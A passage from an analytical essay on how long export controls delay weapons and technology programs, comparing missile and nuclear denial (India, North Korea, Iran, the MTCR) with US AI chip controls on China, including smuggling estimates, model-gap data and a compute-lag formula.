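By this estimate, denial explains about 60 percent of the gap. Twelve years is probably too high, because by 1994 ISRO had already tested a small engine and had some contact with the Russian design. If the engineers' forecast of ten years from 1993 was realistic for a program without help, the refusal delayed it by about six and a half years. ISRO administrators told Down To Earth at the time (*Indian officials optimistic*) that working in-house would delay the program by at least seven years. The import forecast may also have been too optimistic,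 because a team that later needed nearly 20 years might have struggled even with Russian training. A delay of roughly seven to twelve years fits the evidence best.

ISRO itself caused some of the remaining delay. In the mid-1970s a French company had offered its engine technology for 10 million rupees, a thousandth of the later French price, but ISRO declined because it wanted to concentrate on another engine. In 1983 an internal team delivered a 15-volume plan for an Indian design. If ISRO had started at once and taken the 15 years it expected, it would have had an engine around the end of 1998, only two years later than under the Soviet contract. Instead it spent years looking for a seller. After 1993 it chose to copy the Russian engine, a complicated design that required unfamiliar materials and manufacturing methods. Pakistan had similar trouble building centrifuges from stolen plans.

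The refusal delayed India's launcher less than it delayed the engine. ISRO had planned a first launch in 1995 or 1996, and the rocket flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage. The Russian equipment was heavier and less efficient than promised. Four of the first six launches that used it failed, and it caused two of those failures.

This probably did not delay any Indian missile. Military missiles do not use cryogenic engines, because such cold fuel is hard to keep ready for launch at short notice. American officials worried more that India would learn skills it could apply to weapons, such as how to integrate rocket stages. But India had tested its medium-range Agni missile in 1989, two years before the contract, and by 2012 it was developing a version with a range of about 5,000 kilometers. The longest delay that anyone can document with reasonable confidence was therefore to a civilian rocket.

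### North Korea and its customers

North Korea obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980 and learned to copy and enlarge them. By the early 1990s it was developing the Nodong, with a range of about 1,000 kilometers, and selling Iran and Syria smaller Scuds and the means to make them. Bowen writes that by January 1993 North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation of the MTCR. American sanctions had little effect. North Korea was already under a comprehensive embargo, and missile sales were a major source of income.

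Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3 are both based on North Korea's Nodong, so neither country had to develop a missile of that range from scratch. Ellis (2001) recounts in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship in June 1999 and found machine tools, missile parts and Scud blueprints in 148 crates labeled as water purification machinery. The ship's papers listed Malta as the destination, but Ellis thinks the cargo was probably going to Pakistan. Joshua Pollack, cited by Karp, later found that North Korea's missile exports had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s. He attributes the decline partly to export controls and interdiction but more to a shortage of buyers.

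Analysts long believed that North Korea had developed its missiles mostly by itself. They began to doubt this in October 2010, when the country displayed the Musudan, which appeared to derive from a Soviet submarine missile. A later analysis argued that even North Korea's Scuds and Nodongs relied on Russian supplies. Russia had belonged to the MTCR since 1995, so Karp concluded that Russia's compliance looked dubious or its law enforcement "comical."

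In 2012 experts were debating whether North Korea would deploy a mobile intercontinental missile within five years, and some were skeptical because its long-range launches had failed. North Korea tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017. The next month Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argued that it could not have progressed so fast without outside help. He thought the country had acquired a modified Soviet engine through illicit dealers in Russia or Ukraine. Ukraine denied involvement, and American intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably make such engines itself.

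The dispute bears on how much denial could still have achieved. If Elleman was right, North Korea still needed foreign engines more than thirty years after it got its first Scuds, and better enforcement in one or two countries might have delayed its intercontinental missile by years. If the intelligence officials were right, North Korea needed little that suppliers could still withhold.

A 1995 American intelligence estimate predicted that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States within 15 years, partly because the MTCR had limited the supply of missile technology. The forecast held, and North Korea's test came 22 years after it. But a review panel led by Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, objected that the estimate relied too heavily on a voluntary regime. The forecast could also have come true because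 North Korea was poor and isolated.

Iran's missile program drew on several suppliers, including Russian firms. During the 1990s the United States gave Russia intelligence about these firms and made lucrative space contracts depend partly on Russia stopping their assistance. Russia canceled at least one contract for missile motors in 1997 and adopted a catch-all export rule in January 1998. Robert Gallucci, the American envoy, saw "steady progress" for about a year, then said progress had halted by January 1999.

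By 2012 Iran had a large missile industry of its own, but experts disagreed about how much it still needed from abroad. American officials alleged in cables that Chinese-made rocket parts were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin thought export controls could no longer stop Iran but could still delay it a little, because imports mainly helped it move faster. Iran also continued to benefit from foreign designs. A missile it paraded in 2017 was probably derived from North Korea's Musudan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

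### Mistry's comparison

*Containing Missile Proliferation*, by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, is the most systematic comparison of these programs and covers four groups of countries. The table adds what became of their missiles, mostly as Karp and Graham and Mistry describe it.

| Countries | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa | Gave up long-range missiles and joined the MTCR |
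| South Korea, Taiwan, Arab states | South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up long-range missile programs; Egypt and Syria had longer-range Scuds by 2006 |
| Israel, India, Pakistan | All had tested missiles with ranges over 1,000 kilometers by 2006 |
| North Korea, Iran | Both had done so by 2006, and North Korea later reached intercontinental range |

Mistry finds that the regime thwarted several regional powers in its first decade, but that others later tested medium-range missiles. He told the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005) that technology controls can delay a program but that countries undermine them over time. He thought that by then only sustained diplomacy or a devastating war could halt the North Korean and Iranian programs.

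Most of the countries that stopped wanted something from the United States, such as military protection, trade or help with a space program. South Korea joined the MTCR only after Washington agreed that it could keep smaller missiles and build larger space rockets. Miller found much the same pattern with nuclear sanctions. It is therefore hard to tell whether these countries stopped because they could not get parts or because they had more to gain by stopping.

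A list from before the regime existed gives a slightly fairer test, because nobody could have chosen its cases by their outcomes. Bowen identifies the five countries whose rocket programs most worried Washington around 1980 as India, Israel, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan. Three of the five gave up their long-range missile programs. But the list left out North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, which later became the main concerns. Some of the retreats were also temporary. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* counts South Korea and Taiwan among the countries whose new missiles now challenge the regime.

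### The few statistical studies

There is far less statistical research on missiles than on nuclear weapons. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, which studies whether missiles make crises more likely, states that there is "almost no theoretical or empirical scholarship" on them.

*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008), the most relevant study, covers 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. A country's likelihood of acquiring ballistic missiles rose nonlinearly with the number of its neighbors that had them. Norms arising from the MTCR made acquisition less likely, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbors' missiles. Air defenses made acquisition more likely, because missiles could get through where aircraft might not.

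The MTCR existed for only about the last ten of those 31 years. The Soviet Union, the largest exporter of complete missiles, collapsed in the middle of that decade, and several of its customers lost their main supplier for reasons unrelated to the regime. A drop in acquisitions after 1987 could therefore come from the regime or from the Soviet collapse. Barkley studies whether countries acquired missiles, so the result cannot be used to estimate years of delay for a country that was trying to build its own.

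*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), an undergraduate research paper, compiled data on every ballistic missile that countries held in May 2017. It concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles and limited new missile powers to fairly basic models. The second finding fits the spread of Scuds, but countries new to missiles would probably have started with simple ones even without the regime. *Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) examines whether MTCR membership, along with threats, type of government and related technology, affects how advanced a country's cruise missiles are. However, membership is a poor measure of whether a country was denied technology, because members can buy more easily from one another.

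### Drones and the record to 2026

Assessments of the regime differ partly because people judge it by different standards. Karp notes that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four in 2012, which looks like success. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report prepared for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that the regime had not achieved its core purpose. Both assessments can be true because the four included the countries that suppliers most wanted to stop.

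The number of countries with any ballistic missile has not fallen. Graham and Mistry counted more than 25 with short-range missiles in 2006. Some countries have since bought theirs from the United States, which sells a short-range missile to its allies within the MTCR's rules. FRS (2024), a French research institute, lists the United Arab Emirates in 2010 and Bahrain in 2019, along with orders from Poland and Romania. Adding these four brings the total to about thirty, depending on whether heavy guided rockets are counted. This total is a poor measure of the regime's record because it treats a permitted sale to Poland the same as North Korea's sales to Iran.

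The regime's strong presumption against selling long-range missiles also covers large drones, and the Hudson Institute argues that including drones has distracted from the regime's main purpose. Changing the regime's text requires every member's consent, so the United States changed its own interpretation instead. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour as less sensitive items, which it could approve case by case. In 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of military aircraft.

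Russia and China can now use the same argument for their own exports, and MTCR members have few ways to stop them. Russia has also become a customer for North Korean ballistic missiles, which it has fired at Ukraine since late 2023. An MTCR member is therefore helping to pay for the missile industry that other members have tried hardest to restrict.

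## What controls on AI chips have delayed so far

Washington has changed its rules on AI chips even more often than its rules on drones. Since October 2022 it has restricted which chips China can buy, which machines China can use to make its own, and most recently how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. It has also dropped or loosened several of these restrictions. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by several months for most of that time. This gap doesn't show how much delay the controls caused, because Chinese developers might have trailed without them.

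### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It had sent notices to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In a later notice, BIS divided the rule into restrictions on advanced chips and sales for supercomputers, which limit what China can buy, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which limit what China can produce.

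Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly these weaker models. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 that year. In this period the controls lowered the quality of the chips available to China, but China could still buy a great many.

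In October 2023, BIS restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended those restrictions to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024, it added 140 companies and organizations to its list of restricted buyers. Its stated goal was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm. At the same time, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

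In 2025 American policy reversed several times. In January, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. On 13 May, under the new Trump administration, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule (update to Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In April the administration had begun requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it lifted the restriction in July. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In November the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and in return China suspended new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

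On 8 December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications to sell such chips to China case by case; previously, it presumed it would refuse them. An exporter may ship to China no more than half as many units as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

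BIS meanwhile tightened its rules for Chinese companies abroad. After it stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule, some of these companies may have bought advanced chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, BIS said in guidance that they still needed licenses because that requirement predated the abandoned rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers they did not own. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop them from using remote access to get around the controls on shipments.

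Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny number for a leading AI developer. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

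### Chinese chip production

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and they are less powerful. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei's total will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

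Memory supply limits Huawei's chip production more than processor supply does. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make enough processors for tens of millions of Huawei chips a year if it made nothing else. But Epoch calculates that Chinese factories will supply enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only about 240,000 of them. Huawei makes up most of the difference by using slower memory in half of its chips and by drawing on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled.

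Chinese companies bought more than ten million units of foreign memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, much as Pakistan hurried to buy centrifuge equipment in the 1970s. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would mean the memory controls had taken about two years to have their full effect.

Equipment controls mainly affect chip quality. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's chips. We have a fairly good idea of what Huawei would have done without the controls. Its main AI chip in 2025 contained TSMC-made processors and Korean memory, and it would probably have gone on using these parts if it could have ordered them freely. The controls have therefore almost certainly held back Huawei's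 chips, but we cannot infer from this how far they have held back Chinese AI models.

### Smuggled and rented compute

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. First it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Then it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many each one sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well. But the first depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported diversion.

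Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, or about 10 percent of China's capacity to train AI models. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* adds that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

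These estimates leave out rented computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. Most of China's total comes from its two largest sources, Chinese chips and remote access to data centers abroad. The controls generally allowed this remote access until November 2026.

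### The gap between Chinese and American models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines many tests into one score and measures the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind.

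Other measures show a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports the same figure from a Mozilla study of Chinese models. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had overtaken the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Those tests covered only coding, while CAISI tested DeepSeek in five fields.

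The choice of method also matters because companies release models only every few months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. Measuring from the weaker American model gives a longer gap than measuring from the stronger one, so scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

Scores can also make China's lag look shorter than it is, because a small difference in score can take months to close. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led by 2.7 percent, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023.

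### Turning a compute shortage into a lag

If two countries' computing power grows at the same rate, the one with less will reach any given level later. The lag is the time it needs to grow by the size of its shortage:

lag in years = ln(S) / ln(g)

Here S is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and g is the factor by which each side's compute grows per year. If S is 10 and g is 4, the lag is ln(10)/ln(4), or about 1.7 years.

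Epoch's data on individual models give a nearly identical growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which implies growth of 3.9 times a year and again a lag of 1.7 years. But Epoch calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, and it estimates that GPT-5, released a month later, took only 6.6 × 10²⁵. With GPT-5 as the end point, growth is 1.6 times a year and the lag is 4.8 years. Chip production is growing at a rate between these two. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1 times a year, which gives a lag of just over three years.

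All of these are far longer than the observed gap of seven or eight months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used less than a hundredth of the compute of Grok 4, a shortfall that implies a lag of 3.5 years. Yet it reached a score that an American model had first passed in April 2025, less than seven months earlier.

Better algorithms explain much of this. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and Kimi K2 Thinking easily outscored GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. A developer catching up can use methods that did not exist when the leader first reached that level. If better methods multiply the value of each unit of compute by a every year, and both sides have them, the formula becomes:

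lag in years = ln(S) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

For example, if methods double the value of compute each year (a = 2) and compute itself grows 3.9 times a year, a tenfold shortage produces a lag of about 13 months instead of 20. The lag is longer if the leader keeps its methods secret, and shorter if the follower can learn directly from the leader's models.

Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers, to make up for scarce chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output for this purpose. This is a kind of route substitution, and it leaves Chinese developers partly dependent on the companies they are trying to overtake.

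### What limits Chinese developers

DeepSeek's experience suggests that an AI developer needs good software for its chips as well as enough of them. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and then went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had an unusual advantage because its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, began building up chips long before the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that High-Flyer had 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

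More recent evidence comes from people familiar with two other Chinese developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, and said the new rule on data centers could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

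In the meantime Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says the model's design lets it match others about three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI has offset part of its shortage with a better algorithm.

Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which had not happened when the article appeared, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the harm. The rental market offers a little independent evidence. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months, which would be only slightly larger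 than CAISI's estimate for May.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Epoch's forecasts are the best evidence for this view. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. With ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic memory, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

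Critics answer that the controls gave Huawei customers it would never have won from Nvidia. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose nearly fourteenfold, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. Epoch doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, but describes how its growth could reinforce itself. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips run more of their work on Huawei's, find the faults, and help Huawei improve its software and later designs.

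Huawei's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 2025 chips relied on foreign processors and memory. The Chinese government also wanted a domestic industry well before October 2022. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, according to King's College London, and Chinese regulators rejected the H20 after the US government had agreed to allow its sale. Beijing might have favored Huawei without American controls, though probably less urgently and with more resistance from developers who preferred Nvidia.

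The American refusal to sell China finished chips also creates demand for Huawei's, while the refusal to sell equipment and memory limits how many Huawei can make. The controls could therefore have raised Huawei's sales and still left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. By Epoch's figures, Huawei's 2026 output falls far short of what Nvidia might have sold in an unrestricted Chinese market.

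The critics may have a stronger case in the longer run. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least thirteen times Huawei's output in 2026. Foreign suppliers could no longer withhold these chips from China.

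### What would have happened without the controls

The seven-month gap between models could be larger or smaller than the delay that the controls caused. The controls account for three months if Chinese developers would have been four months behind without them, and for nine if they would have been two months ahead. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show what the gap was before them. The gap in the AI Index scores has narrowed since May 2023, but Chinese companies were just starting to compete with GPT-4 then and would probably have caught up somewhat under almost any policy.

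The difference in investment could also explain the gap. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures leave out Chinese state funds, but they suggest that Chinese companies would have had fewer chips than American ones even if they could have bought them freely. Still, Chinese companies seem to have wanted more chips than they got, since smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

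The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the delay if S measures China's compute against what China would have had without the controls, instead of against America's. The table uses growth of 3.9 times a year and ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 14 percent of the world's compute. It assumes that any extra chips China got would have reduced other buyers' supply by the same number.

| China's compute without controls | Share of world total | Delay from compute alone | Delay if better methods also double its value yearly |
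|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times actual | 21% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 times actual | 28% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 times actual | 42% | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5 times actual | 70% | 14 months | 9 months |

China could hardly have bought 70 percent of the world's AI chips, and even 42 percent seems high given how much more American companies were spending. A delay of a few months to about ten months by the end of 2025 therefore seems more plausible than one of several years. At the slower growth rate of 2.1 times a year, tripled compute would mean a delay of 18 months, or nine with better methods. Test scores measure only the quality of a country's best model. A chip shortage may do more to limit how many people can use that model and how many experiments its developers can run.

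By the same arithmetic, if smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, enforcement that stopped all smuggling would have added about two to four months to the lag. Rented compute probably shortened the lag at least as much as smuggling did.

The November 2026 rule will make a delay easier to measure, because it cuts off one known source of overseas computing power on a known date and Moonshot releases models on a regular schedule. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor is due around January 2027. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power and the model arrives in July 2027, six months would be a reasonable first estimate of the delay. But American companies are also making distillation harder, so the chip rule might not have caused the whole delay.

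## How far the comparison between fissile material and AI chips holds

The nuclear record is a guide to chip controls only if AI chips resemble fissile material in the ways that affect delay. The argument from one to the other has five premises:

1. AI developers cannot do without a scarce physical input.
2. Few suppliers make it.
3. Those suppliers can agree to refuse the same buyers.
4. Substitutes are slow.
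5. Somebody can use the time gained.

Each premise can be partly true, and weakness in one limits what the others can achieve. Even perfect cooperation among suppliers gains little time if the buyer can find a substitute within months, and a long delay is wasted if nobody uses it.

### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." They reason that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the force of a nuclear explosion. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than algorithms or data.

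*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recommends chip controls mainly to stop "rogue actors" such as terrorists. For rival great powers it proposes deterrence, in which no power would try to dominate AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The United States, by contrast, uses chip controls mainly against China. The nuclear record should be a better guide to the paper's policy than to the US one, because a small group with no chip industry has more in common with Libya than China does.

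Critics have mostly attacked the deterrence proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals would struggle to tell how close each other was to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If they are right, chip controls that gave the United States such a lead could provoke an attack.

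Other researchers make the comparison more cautiously. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the October 2022 chip controls as the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to build, and depends on physical assets governments can monitor. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She finds the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing which policies would fail for AI.

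In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that governments cannot fully withhold any of its inputs, and that its strategic value grows gradually. But they accept that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up." They mainly object to the hope of preventing AI from spreading, so their title overstates their disagreement with people who only want to delay China.

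### Whether chips are a necessary input

Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in one year, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. This shows which chips they preferred while they could get American ones, but doesn't prove that they couldn't have managed with others.

Every AI developer needs chips of some kind, but the amount needed for a given result keeps falling. Better algorithms can replace much of the compute, as Moonshot showed with Kimi K2 Thinking. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, requires a minimum amount of fissile material however it is designed.

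Chips also differ from uranium in that they do the processing, while uranium is the material that an enrichment plant processes (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge. Its owner can use it to train one model after another, or for something unrelated to AI research.

The range of those other uses is a serious problem for denial. A LessWrong post, *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, notes that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. AI chips can serve almost any business that uses software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a RAND and Perry World House collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs facilities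 that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A government that refuses to sell chips therefore gives up much more trade than one that refuses to sell uranium, and has a harder time telling which buyers are dangerous.

But comparing chips only with uranium is misleading, because nuclear suppliers also refused to sell many goods with ordinary uses, such as inverters. American controls cover only advanced chips, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* puts the number of organizations working at the frontier of AI in the tens. Chips are therefore much like the dual-use goods that suppliers began to control together in 1992, although the market for chips is far larger.

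### Whether the suppliers are few and can agree

Chip production is more concentrated than nuclear production was. The Leverhulme Centre counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Britain had to approach eleven governments about inverters in 1978 and 1979, whereas Washington mainly needed the Netherlands' agreement to stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

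The concentration of suppliers makes it harder for a buyer to play them against each other, at least for the best equipment. Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn how to make these products. They also note that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading quickly.

Belfield says the controls need the cooperation of four producers, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement," modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its limits on nuclear exports. The closest precedent for such cooperation against a superpower is CoCom, an informal committee of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Its members restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

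*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, argues that the group's members had better conditions for cooperation than today's chip suppliers do. They saw the Soviet Union as a more immediate danger than most American allies now see in China, and they traded much less with the Soviets than those allies do with China. Even so, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, which investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers. The study also finds that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to defect.

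The United States has itself been an inconsistent supplier, partly because it wants several things from chip exports. In 2025, for example, it decided to allow H200 sales to China. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 as an attempt to control technology, promote American products and gain leverage for deals with other countries. Nuclear suppliers also mixed commercial and strategic aims, which weakened their restraint.

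Nuclear suppliers probably caused more delay by withholding skilled people than by withholding drawings, and one part of the current effort to control AI chips closely follows that evidence. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop the staff of two equipment makers, Tokyo Electron and ASML, from maintaining machines in Chinese factories.

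Chip suppliers also lack anything like IAEA inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. But *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes firmware locks that could make diverted chips useless, which nuclear inspectors never had.

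### Whether substitutes are slow

If suppliers refuse to sell China chips, it can make its own, rent compute, use better algorithms or copy finished models, and each option has a different weakness.

Chinese chipmaking has advanced further than many supporters of the controls hoped. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end processors in 2026. But according to the Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working*, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly yields about a third as many working chips from the same amount of silicon. China also lacks the memory to use many of its processors.

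Older equipment is a worse substitute in AI than it was in the nuclear field. A 1960s centrifuge can make uranium that is as suitable for a bomb as uranium from the latest centrifuge. An older lithography machine makes slower or more expensive chips, so the buyer remains at a disadvantage even when the machine works.

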